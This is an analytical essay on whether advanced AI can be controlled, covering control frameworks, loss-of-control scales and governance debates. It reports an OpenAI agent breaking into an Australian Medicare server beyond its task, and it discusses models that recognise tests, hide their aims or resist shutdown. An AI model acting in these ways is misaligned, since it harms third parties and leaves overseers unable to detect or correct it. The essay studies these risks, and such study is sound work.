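In 2023 Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, gave a different reason to think that control would fail in the long run. The argument, which draws on the work of the philosopher Forrest Landry, is about AI that has become self-sufficient, with machines mining the materials, making the chips and doing the repairs without people.

The parts of such a system would wear out, and the machines would replace them with copies and new designs. Some versions would happen to change their surroundings in ways that helped them last longer or spread, and these would become more common even if no AI intended it. Computer hardware also works well in conditions that people could not survive. For example, factories use extreme heat to make chips, and the chips run best when cold. Ellen argues that, over time, evolution would favour machines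 that made the Earth more suitable for hardware and less suitable for people. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

Ellen argues that even an AI with good aims could not be relied on to notice the change and correct it, because a control system can detect and correct only a small fraction of the effects its parts have on the world, while evolution acts on all of them. More intelligence would not help, because a more intelligent system would have more parts and more effects to track.

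Critics answer that evolution needs variation, and engineers can make copying errors extremely rare. Suppose machines keep three copies of a piece of code, each with a one in a thousand chance of corruption between checks, and restore it by majority vote. If the errors are independent, the chance that the majority is wrong is about three in a million. With seven copies, it is about one in 29 billion. Ellen accepts that redundancy works for systems such as aircraft software, where engineers know what they have to protect. But an AI that learns changes its own code deliberately, and it cannot predict how the new code will affect the world.

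Another critic pointed out that most Hindus have refused to eat cows for thousands of years, though beef would be useful food. An AI civilisation might similarly keep a rule against harming the Earth. Ellen replied that a few thousand years is a short time in human evolution, that machines would evolve much faster, and that cows need nearly the same conditions as people.

Ellen is right that no control system can track everything, but that includes the systems that succeed. The team that cleared Macquarie Island of rabbits knew very little of what each rabbit did. To show that control must fail, Ellen would also have to show that harmful changes would build up faster than the AI could find and reverse them. The argument does not show this, because it includes no rates of change or correction. Its conclusion also depends on people letting AI become self-sufficient.

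Turing's and Ashby's results rule out a checker that is right about every program and a regulator that can cancel more kinds of disturbance than it has responses for. No one can guarantee full control of an arbitrary AI system. But the theorems don't determine how much partial control people can have. That depends on how well people can measure what an AI is doing, how quickly they can respond, and whether the AI tries to stop them.

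## Whether control comes in degrees

An engineer may use "control" to mean that a machine does what its operator tells it, while a voter may use it to mean that the country is going roughly where its people want. Either can be true without the other, so people who disagree about whether AI is getting out of control may just mean different things by the word. They also disagree about whether control comes in degrees or is all or nothing.

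### Setting goals and achieving them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them. The goal must not be a foregone conclusion, so nobody controls the sunrise. Someone who wins the lottery without cheating has not controlled it, because they could not win reliably. The definition does not require control over any particular thing, so people might keep a reliable food supply without directly controlling the AI systems that help to run it. Controlling one thing may also not be enough to achieve a goal, since a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook still goes hungry.

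Chin and colleagues think control has four requirements. People must be able to choose goals and replace those that fail. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and enough different responses to deal with whatever disturbs the system. Finally, if they divide the work, those who do it must have compatible goals. For example, a delivery company cannot steer every truck, so it sets routes and pays drivers bonuses for arriving on time.

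Each requirement can be partly met. A powerful heating system that measures the temperature once a year can produce enough heat but will rarely supply it at the right time. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A boiler may be able to heat a house in a blizzard, but it won't if its owner has set it never to run at full power.

Control also depends on who has it and over which goals. A shop that fails to sell one product can drop it and stay in business, so it misses a minor goal but achieves a more important one. A company may get what it wants from an AI system while its customers lose control of something they care about.

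The word "attainable" causes a problem for this definition. A prisoner who wants only to make the bed every morning has an attainable goal and reliably achieves it, so the definition would count the prisoner as in control. Likewise, people who lowered their ambitions as they lost power could count as in control throughout. To tell whether people are losing control, one would have to compare what they can achieve with a fixed list of things they care about, including things they have given up on.

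### Meaningful human control

Many governments and researchers use the phrase "meaningful human control". *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 it was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Most participants liked the principle, but they have never agreed on a definition, and the United States complained that it was too vague to apply. Liu and Xu want people to understand how a system decides, to be able to intervene effectively, and to be answerable for the result. Being answerable doesn't mean being able to prevent harm, since a commander may be to blame for launching a missile that nobody can call back.

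Anthony Aguirre, who doubts that people could meaningfully control a superintelligence, requires five properties:

- Comprehensibility: people can understand what the system is doing and why.
- Goal modification: they can change what it is trying to achieve.
- Behavioural boundaries: they can set limits that it will not cross.
- Decision override: they can block or reverse a particular decision.
- Emergency shutdown: they can switch it off.

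People often have some of the five without the others. In the flash crash, the Chicago exchange could pause trading without understanding the crash or changing any trader's aims. The list is therefore more useful as a description of how much control people have, and what kind, than as a pass-or-fail test.

Still, the properties support one another, since a shutdown button is of little use to people who cannot tell when to press it. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) try to build some of this dependence into a property they call shutdown instructability. They prove that a system with this property will shut down when appropriate, leave people their autonomy and avoid harming its user. The proof does not show that any trained model has the property.

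The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2022 that control has several dimensions. It can be direct, like a driver's control of a car, or indirect, like the control a passenger has by telling the driver where to go. It can also be robust or fragile. Nyholm also argued that more control is not always better. Self-control is usually good, but control over other people, as in slavery, is not. Full control of AI could also be dangerous if only one person had it.

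### The claim that people never had control

The computer scientist Edward Lee argued in 2021 that people cannot lose control of technology because they never had it. Watson and Brezovec, whose 2025 paper Chin and colleagues discuss, go further and argue that social systems reproduce themselves by their own internal logic, so an outsider can "perturb" them but never command them. They describe political systems as "turbulent ecologies" and control as a fantasy. Instead, they recommend "attunement", which means observing how a system works and shaping its conditions in ways it can absorb.

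Chin and colleagues reply that the disagreement is largely about words, because observing a system and shaping its conditions is much of what they mean by control. They are mostly right, but the choice of words matters. In the early 1980s the Federal Reserve ended high inflation in the United States. In 2008 Zimbabwe's central bank could also perturb its economy, but prices there were doubling about once a day. If we say only that both banks perturbed their economies, we still need a word for the ability to bring down inflation, which the Fed had and Zimbabwe's central bank had lost.

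Lee's argument works against full control but not against partial control, which people have had over inflation, fishing fleets and much else. It shows that people who warn of losing control should say which goals we can achieve now but could no longer achieve if we lost it.

### Three grades of lost control

Official definitions of losing control cover very different events. A European Union code of practice for AI developers refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report* refers to systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". If a coding agent wiped a company's database after being told to change nothing, the incident would arguably meet the first definition but not the second.

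Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety group Apollo Research, therefore proposed a scale. They rate an event by its severity, meaning how many people it harms and how badly, and by its persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. The scale has three grades:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but possible, perhaps at great cost.
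- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

They do not count deviation as loss of control, and they set the threshold between the two at $1.4 billion of economic damage. They reached this figure by adjusting a 2011 US government threshold for inflation. The government treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion.

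A review of what other researchers worry about covered 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, but only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. Eight of these were bounded and four were strict. These counts show what people have written about, not what is likely. The least expensive of the 12 would cost about $30 billion, so any threshold below that would have included the same scenarios. The $1.4 billion threshold is a reasonable convention, but it was not derived from the scenarios.

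A more serious weakness is that Stix and colleagues' scale is meant to measure severity and persistence separately but uses the same dollar estimate for both. Suppose one failure does $2 billion of damage in an afternoon and then stops, while another does $2 billion over ten years because nobody can remove it. They are equally severe, but the second is far more persistent, and a single dollar figure cannot show the difference.

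The scale also leaves out gradual disempowerment because Stix and colleagues consider its outcome too uncertain. But they warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which the damage has yet to appear and nobody can say when control ended.

### The Medicare breach

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from government emails and text messages. OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to look into medical spending. It tried to get unpublished data from another Australian health agency, failed, and turned to the Medicare portal. There it found a way to run commands on the server through the public page without a password. It read some of the server's program files and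 settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or deleted anything.

Nobody noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the team emailed the public tip address of the agency that runs the portal. The agency's staff read the message the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September, 88 days after the breach. The prime minister's office learned of it four days later.

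Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the model was for internal use and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation unacceptable and ordered an urgent review (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). In October an OpenAI executive apologised to a parliamentary committee and described new security measures (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

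On the Apollo scale, this was almost certainly a deviation rather than a loss of control. The known damage is a small fraction of the $1.4 billion threshold, and the government did not have to shut down anything important to contain it. Even if the threshold were scaled to Australia's economy, which is about a seventeenth the size of America's, it would be around $80 million.

The extent of the breach is less clear. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that three other government systems were potentially compromised, while Coker reported no evidence of a wider compromise of the Medicare agency's own network. Both could be true if the other systems belonged to other agencies. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI also used the plural for both "models" and the government "websites" they accessed.

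Persistence is the hardest part to grade because stopping the agent would have been easy, but for nearly two months nobody at OpenAI knew there had been anything to stop. If it had been copying patient records or planting software, the harm could have continued all that time. The low grade reflects what the agent happened to do on that server, and is little evidence of how well anyone was watching it. Stix and colleagues allow for this when they call some deviations possible "canaries in the coal mine".

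The other accounts of control add some details that the grade omits. On Aguirre's list, OpenAI had emergency shutdown available throughout but did not use it, much like the boiler that never runs at full power. On Chin's account, the loop failed at sensing, and the degree of control depends on whose control is being assessed. The Medicare agency lost control over who could run commands on its server, while the Australian government kept enough control to order a review and plan new laws, though it started three months late.

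Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the access and permissions its task requires. A list of approved websites would probably have prevented this breach without any improvement in the model's character. It would also have made the agent worse at its job of finding data.

### Partial safety with existential stakes

Roman Yampolskiy argues that partial control is not good enough for an AI system that could end humanity, because humanity would not survive a single failure.

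The objection is strongest for systems that act very often. Suppose AI systems make a billion decisions a day, and each decision has a one in a trillion chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is then one in a thousand each day, and about 31 per cent over a year.

However, an outcome can be all-or-nothing while control over it varies smoothly. Imagine someone rowing above a waterfall, where the current in kilometres per hour is 500 divided by the distance to the edge in metres. The current runs at 2.5 kilometres per hour at 200 metres and 5 at 100 metres, so someone who can row at 5 kilometres per hour can escape only from more than 100 metres away. At 99 metres, a rower pulling as hard as possible loses less than a metre in the first minute and can still steer left or right, but will eventually go over the edge without help.

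The rower's influence shrinks gradually, but there is still a point of no return, and where it lies depends on how fast they can row. Someone who can row at 6 kilometres per hour can escape from 83 metres away, so a small gain in strength saves some people who would otherwise have died. Yampolskiy is right that having some influence left doesn't save a rower who has passed that point, but that doesn't make extra control worthless before it.

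Partial reductions in risk also make a large difference over time. If the chance of an irreversible catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through a century without one is about 37 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year it is about 90 per cent, and at 0.01 per cent it is about 99 per cent.

Over a long enough period, though, any fixed yearly risk of disaster makes disaster almost certain. Even at 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding it for a thousand years is only about 37 per cent. Stix and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a different argument. They expect society to come to depend on AI systems with enough access and ability to cause a disaster, and they think faults would still occur occasionally even if developers solved alignment. Society would then have to keep preventing disaster indefinitely.

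The total risk can stay low if the yearly risk keeps falling. For example, a yearly risk that starts at 1 per cent and halves every year adds up to only about 2 per cent over all future years. Nobody knows whether safeguards will improve that fast, and we can't work it out from Yampolskiy's argument or from the arithmetic.

A 2 per cent chance of extinction is far more than any regulator would accept from a power station. So "partial safety is not enough" can be a reasonable judgement about how much risk to accept, particularly while people can still choose not to build the most dangerous systems, but it is wrong if it means that partial safety achieves nothing.

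### Control over the parts and over the whole

An essay by the Internet Governance Project, which is sceptical about AI escaping control, distinguishes three orders of control. The first is control by a single person or machine pursuing a purpose. The second arises when many of them interact through prices, laws and institutions, with nobody directly in command. The third is public policy, which adjusts the other two indirectly and often weakly. The essay argues that AI cannot become truly autonomous, because people give machines their purposes. Yet OpenAI's researchers, who chose the purpose of the agent that broke into Medicare's portal, did not choose the break-in.

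Even perfect control of the first kind does not guarantee the others. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with fake evidence made by AI. Suppose 1,000 litigants each submit 10 documents a month to a court whose staff can check 12,000. If each litigant then gets an obedient AI system and submits 50, the staff can check fewer than a quarter of the documents, and the court can no longer reliably tell true evidence from false. This happens even though every AI system did what its user wanted and none gained any power. Gradual disempowerment would be the same problem on a much larger scale.

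A system's total behaviour can also be predictable when nobody controls its parts. Grid operators don't decide when anyone boils a kettle, but they can plan for a city's total demand. Suppose a million households each use half a kilowatt on average, and each household's use at any moment typically differs from that average by half a kilowatt. If households act independently, most of these differences cancel out, and the total typically differs from its average of 500 megawatts by only half a megawatt, or 0.1 per cent.

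This works only while the households act independently. If a tenth of them switch on a two-kilowatt kettle at half-time in a football match, demand jumps by 200 megawatts, or 40 per cent. Copies of one AI model are more like viewers of the same match, because a prompt that misleads one will probably mislead the rest. People can also safely ignore what each household does because no single kettle can black out a city, but they could not safely ignore a single AI agent that could help someone make a pathogen.

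## Which lessons carry over to advanced AI

The table compares AI with the six earlier kinds of system one feature at a time, because a comparison like the one between kettles and AI agents can fail on one point and hold on others. Asterisks mark the AI entries that experts dispute.

| Feature | Financial markets | National economy | Climate | Fish and pests | Electricity grids | Companies and states | Advanced AI |
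|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known lever | Halts, order limits | Interest rate | Emissions | Quotas, culls, sterile flies | Reserves, load shedding | Laws, taxes, votes | Training, permissions, computing power |
| Speed compared with people | Much faster | Slower | Much slower | Mostly slower | Much faster | About the same | Much faster |
| Chances to learn from failure | Many | Some | Few | Varies by place | Many | Many | Many so far, perhaps none after a takeover* |
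| Reversibility | Partial | Slow and costly | Poor | Varies, often takes decades | Good, within days | Slow | Good in the laboratory, uncertain after release* |
| Dependence on people | Heavy | Total | None | None | Heavy | Total | Heavy now, perhaps slight later* |
| Access to inner workings | Full records of trades | Late statistics | Good physics, coarse measurements | Samples | Good, with gaps | Audits and informers | Exact copies, poor understanding |
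| Ability to model and oppose its controller | Traders have it | People anticipate policy | None | None, though pests evolve | None | Strong | Some now, perhaps much more later* |

### The entries for AI

Developers choose what to train a model on, which tools and data it may use, and how much computing power it gets. These controls are less precise than an interest rate, because nobody can predict how much a given change in training will affect a model's behaviour.

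AI agents act in seconds, and the technology also changes faster than the law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Amodei writes that AI models went from barely being able to program to writing most of the code at big AI companies in four years.

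Developers have had many failures to learn from, including the Medicare breach. Experts disagree about whether the worst kind of failure would leave anyone able to learn from it. They also disagree about reversibility. A developer can restore an earlier version of a model almost immediately, but it cannot recall weights that it has published or that a thief has copied. A very capable AI might also be able to prevent its developer from withdrawing it.

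AI currently depends on people to make its chips, run its power stations and pay its bills. Forecasts differ widely on how long this will last.

Developers can copy a model exactly, rerun it on the same input, and change one part to see what happens, whereas a central bank could not rerun 2021 with a different interest rate. But researchers can explain only fragments of what they find inside a large model. As for opposition, current models sometimes recognise tests and behave differently in them. The most disputed question in the table is probably whether later models will plan against their overseers.

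### Strong and weak comparisons

A lesson from one system carries over to another if whatever made it work in the first is also present in the second. Counting the rows on which the two systems agree would be misleading, because one difference can outweigh six similarities.

Stop Logic worked in the flash crash because every E-mini order had to pass through one exchange. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers is in a similar position because every request passes through them. Markets are also fast and full of people who plan around the rules, so they are the best single comparison for such a model. They are a poor comparison for a model that anyone can download, because requests to it don't all pass through one place where they could be stopped.

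Power grids offer the same lesson about speed, but they don't look for ways around their relays as companies and states do around their rules. However, strikes and whistleblowers restrain an organisation only while it needs people, and courts and elections work only if the organisation moves at roughly their pace.

The climate is a weak guide to an AI model, because the climate does not plan. It is a better guide to the AI industry, where developers are tempted to let others slow down first, as countries are when cutting emissions. In the cod fishery, trawlers' catch per hour stayed high while the stock shrank. Similarly, a model's test scores can stay good while its behaviour elsewhere gets worse.

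Controlling inflation is less comparable to controlling advanced AI than it looks. A public inflation target works partly because firms and workers act on it, but an AI whose aims conflicted with its overseers' would have no reason to cooperate in that way.

### What makes AI easier or harder to control

AI is much easier to test than any of the other systems because people can run many copies of the same model. They can't copy the sea off Newfoundland to test a fishing quota. Suppose a model misbehaves in one task out of 1,000. The chance that it would pass 3,000 independent tests without misbehaving is 0.999^3000, or about 5 per cent, so 3,000 clean tests are fairly good evidence that the true rate is lower than that. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean tests, which is feasible for software.

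The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it misbehaves only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, 3 million clean tests reveal nothing about that behaviour. Researchers could still detect it by looking inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test. But developers under pressure from rivals have less time to look, and any flaw they miss is present in every copy of the model.

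The advantages probably outweigh the difficulties for today's models, since developers have found and repaired many failures. This is much less clear for a model far more capable than its overseers. Such a model would be better at recognising tests, and its workings would probably be harder to understand, so testing and inspection would become less reliable when people most needed them.

### Acting early and changing course

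Several groups have based advice to governments on comparisons like these. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) accepts that AI has unusual capabilities, scale and speed, but argues that the structural problem of intervening in a complex adaptive system "is not novel at all". Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), two legal scholars and a mathematician, give more specific advice in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. They want governments to be able to act early and on a large scale, to keep revising their rules, and to require less evidence before acting.

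Their main example is a pandemic. Closing borders works best before a disease has spread, when officials know least about it, so the case for strong action can weaken as the evidence improves. For AI, they suggest that regulators might tighten safety standards in response to interim results from tests in which people try to make a model misbehave, without waiting for the final report.

Kolt and colleagues argue that the costs of delay can multiply, while the costs of early action only add up. This is their answer to the usual objection that such precaution costs more than it saves. Suppose a fault in a widely used AI system does $1 million of damage in its first week, and the weekly damage then doubles. After ten weeks the total is $1,023 million. A safeguard that costs $5 million a week would cost $50 million by then, so it is worth having if the chance of such a fault is more than about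 5 per cent. If the damage stayed at $1 million a week, the total would be only $10 million, and the safeguard would cost more than it saved. The argument therefore depends on evidence that a particular harm would spread, and harm is more likely to spread if the AI system is closely connected to others.

Kolt and colleagues also favour broad standards over detailed rules, because nobody can foresee every case. Existing AI rules include ways to make changes but do not specify what information should prompt one, and they think this vagueness may be an advantage. The earlier cases suggest it is a weakness. Canadian ministers had discretion over the cod quota in 1989 and used it to allow nearly twice the catch that their own policy implied. American duck hunting rules adapt every year, but officials decided in advance what to count and how the count would change the rules. Flexibility has also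 already allowed AI rules to become weaker. Kolt and colleagues list President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI among the adaptable frameworks, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The think tank New America convened a larger group, which included ecologists, political scientists and computer scientists. In *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues note that the computing power used to train AI has doubled about every six months since 2010. At that rate, it grows about a thousandfold during a five-year parliament. They warn that governments may prioritize AI's risks only after society relies on AI too heavily to change course. They also warn that officials who panic over a new capability could regulate it in a way that makes later dangers harder to remove.

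They recommend institutions that can expand quickly after a surprise and work across borders. One would be a global AI observatory, a neutral scientific body that records incidents, assesses risks and identifies the thresholds at which they become unacceptable. The IPCC already does much of this for the climate, yet emissions are still close to their record high. An observatory would help only those governments that already wanted to act.

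LaForge and colleagues also want publicly funded computing centres and a research effort on the scale of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, so that a few companies do not control AI. This would reduce those companies' power, but if it also let more organisations build the most advanced models, an agreement to slow down would be harder to reach. Phasing out CFCs was easier because only a few firms made them.

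### Navigating instead of controlling

In *Regulation fit-for-complexity*, Judge and Elahi write that regulators must accept that "we navigate rather than control complex systems", and that the illusion of control is dangerous. They recommend constant unease, more cooperation between regulators, and more use of informal influence alongside formal rules. Engineering X, a programme that the Royal Academy of Engineering helped to found, supported the report, but its opinions are not necessarily the Academy's.

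In August 2019, a lightning strike caused a power cut in Britain. The grid's protection worked as intended, disconnecting more than a million customers for about 45 minutes. But the disturbance also tripped the control systems of 60 commuter trains, and half of them needed a technician to restart them. Railway staff evacuated 23 trains, and operators cancelled 371. The grid and the railway had separate regulators, and the problem arose in the connection between the two systems.

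This supports their advice to look beyond a single regulator's boundaries, which also applies to AI that runs inside hospitals or banks. It gives less support to their rejection of control. The grid recovered within the hour because engineers had built in a firm, automatic response, and the railway needed a similar one. Navigation also requires a way to steer, which Judge and Elahi partly accept, since they expect regulators to keep formal powers and use them in more targeted ways.

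### Resilience and "normal technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend a similar policy but start from a different view of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will spread through society slowly, as electricity did, and that people and institutions will keep control of it. They want governments to build resilience, the capacity to limit harm when something unexpected happens. They reject what they call nonproliferation, which includes requiring licences to build powerful models and banning the publication of their weights.

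Their case against nonproliferation is partly practical. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become ever more intrusive. Nonproliferation could also leave most of society relying on a few models with the same weaknesses, much as widespread reliance on Microsoft Windows helped computer worms spread in the 2000s. They prefer defences close to where harm occurs. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email filter can check for signs of an attack.

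Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups. The first three should help whatever AI turns out to be: protecting institutions such as the free press, building technical expertise in government, and adopting practical measures such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. The fourth includes open models and competition between developers. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this group could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course. Governments can change course on most policies, but nobody can recall an open model after its release, so being ready to change course would offer little protection if open models did make a superintelligence harder to control.

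Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements ruled that out. But a speculative risk can still be large, and it made sense to watch the asteroid while the answer was unknown. Unlike an asteroid, an AI system may also behave differently when researchers study it.

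They think developers would catch a dangerously literal AI early, because a robot that robbed a shop when told to fetch paperclips quickly would never get a more important job. The Medicare breach partly fits this account, because the agent was an internal model and not a product. But the agent broke into a real government server, and OpenAI did not notice for weeks. Early tests are a weaker safeguard if failures during them can harm outsiders.

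The strongest historical evidence concerns competition. Steamboat makers, meatpackers and mine owners all competed by cutting corners on safety until regulation made companies bear the costs. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was the most cautious and is now the leader, while Cruise lost its licence after taking more risks. Social media has turned out worse, partly because it is hard to prove what caused a harm. AI agents could turn out like self-driving cars or like social media, depending on whether investigators can trace an agent's actions to the company responsible.

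In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about how little the labour market will change by 2035, but objects that AI might still transform what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor later replied to critics in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that they never meant "normal" to make adapting to AI sound easy, that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, and that they should have stressed resilience to diffuse harms as well as catastrophes. These replies clear up some misunderstandings, but they do not explain how resilience would work against a harm that nobody survives.

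### When one mistake could be final

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, divides AI development into the time before an AI could overpower humanity and the time after. In the first period, people can survive failures and learn from them, but in the second, safety methods have to work the first time, even though developers could test them only on weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot reach if a fault appears in flight.

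The Center for AI Safety's textbook, the AI Safety Book, draws almost the opposite lesson from complex systems. It concludes that AI safety has no permanent solution and will need continuing effort and flexible strategies. Both lessons could be right, since people might have to keep working on safety and also get one critical step right the first time.

First attempts at difficult things sometimes succeed. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on the first try, after earlier crews had rehearsed almost everything except the landing, with Apollo 10 coming within about 15 kilometres of the surface. But the Moon was the same for both crews, whereas a model might behave well only because it is weaker than its overseers, and stop once it no longer is. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strongest if capability jumps suddenly and a model can hide its aims, and weaker if capability grows in small steps and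 early failures resemble later ones. The partial success in training current models is some evidence for the second possibility, though it cannot show that the resemblance will last.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) makes a related argument about the speed of AI development. He compares it to driving at 90 kilometres an hour near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that you can barely see your own hand. He thinks that slowing to 50 is not enough and that the driver needs to stop.

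A car at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 25 metres to stop, so Häggström is right about that speed. At 5 kilometres an hour it needs only about one metre, so a driver who could see two metres ahead could creep forward safely. The right speed for AI development therefore depends on how far ahead developers can detect danger and how quickly they can stop. If tests give some warning, developers might be able to continue, but only at a speed that leaves them time to respond, and if tests cannot give any warning, stopping is the only safe choice.

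### Anthropic's training delay

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that people can make AI's risks very small with the right choices, but only if developers slow down enough to make them. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

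Before this delay, Anthropic had already stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, and another leading company had also paused, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The new delay did not follow an incident. Anthropic may extend it if safety and security have not improved enough by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

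The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland (2026) says in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this estimate is probably slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues.

Competition can have the same effect. Suppose one company would reach some dangerous capability on 1 June and its closest rival on 4 June. If only the first company delays by six weeks, the capability arrives three days later, whereas if both do, it arrives six weeks later. Fudan University summarises a report that makes this case for a joint pause, in which leading laboratories in several countries would stop together and verify that the others had stopped.

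Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland expects this wait to matter more than the training delay, because AI increasingly does the research that produces better AI. If Anthropic kept its promise throughout a period of rapid progress, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would postpone them by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, and nobody has observed such a slowdown.

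Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China will last, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei relies more on American law and on Anthropic setting an example for other companies. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence by doing so itself.

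One developer can do little to slow the field directly, and its influence depends mostly on whether others follow. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI had echoed the CEO's call for guardrails, which requires less sacrifice than matching Anthropic's delay. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much a company has given up by pausing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had reached a stage when it would have used its computers for something else anyway.

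The delay could still serve its stated purpose of making Anthropic's next model safer. The world gains an estimated two or three days, but a company can do a lot to protect its own weights in six weeks.

### What evidence would show that a lesson transfers

The automatic stops used in markets and power grids carry over to advanced AI if they still work when the system acts to prevent a shutdown. Developers could test this by giving capable models a task to finish and an opportunity to disable the stop. They would also have to show that hospitals, banks and other users could manage while the AI was off, because a stop is of little value if nobody dares to use it.

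Steering by feedback would carry over to advanced AI if developers could publish predictions of how a change in training would alter a model's behaviour, and those predictions held for larger models and unfamiliar tasks. At present, developers mostly learn what works after trying it. If they regularly failed to predict the next model's behaviour from repairs to the current one, trial and error would be a poor guide to more advanced systems.

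One lesson from companies is that auditors can restrain an organisation too complex for its directors to follow. Researchers could test whether this carries over to AI by planting faults in one AI system and rewarding another for finding them. The test would have to include cases where both systems could do better by hiding the faults. If AI auditors from different developers kept finding the faults, even when the audited system was more capable than the auditor, Anthony Aguirre's doubts about AI overseers would be much less persuasive.

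Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience approach would be working for ordinary harms if incident records showed that attacks and accidents had become more frequent but did less damage, and that investigators found them in hours instead of months. But records of survivable accidents could not show that the approach would work against an AI able to prevent recovery. That evidence has to come from testing whether weaker systems hide their aims, and whether people can still detect this as the systems improve.

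To show that the lesson of the Montreal Protocol carries over to advanced AI, governments would have to demonstrate that they can verify how much computing power a developer in another country is using for training, and that they can make staying outside an agreement less attractive than joining it. Even a six-week delay by several rival companies, if verified, would be better evidence of this than a much longer delay by one company.
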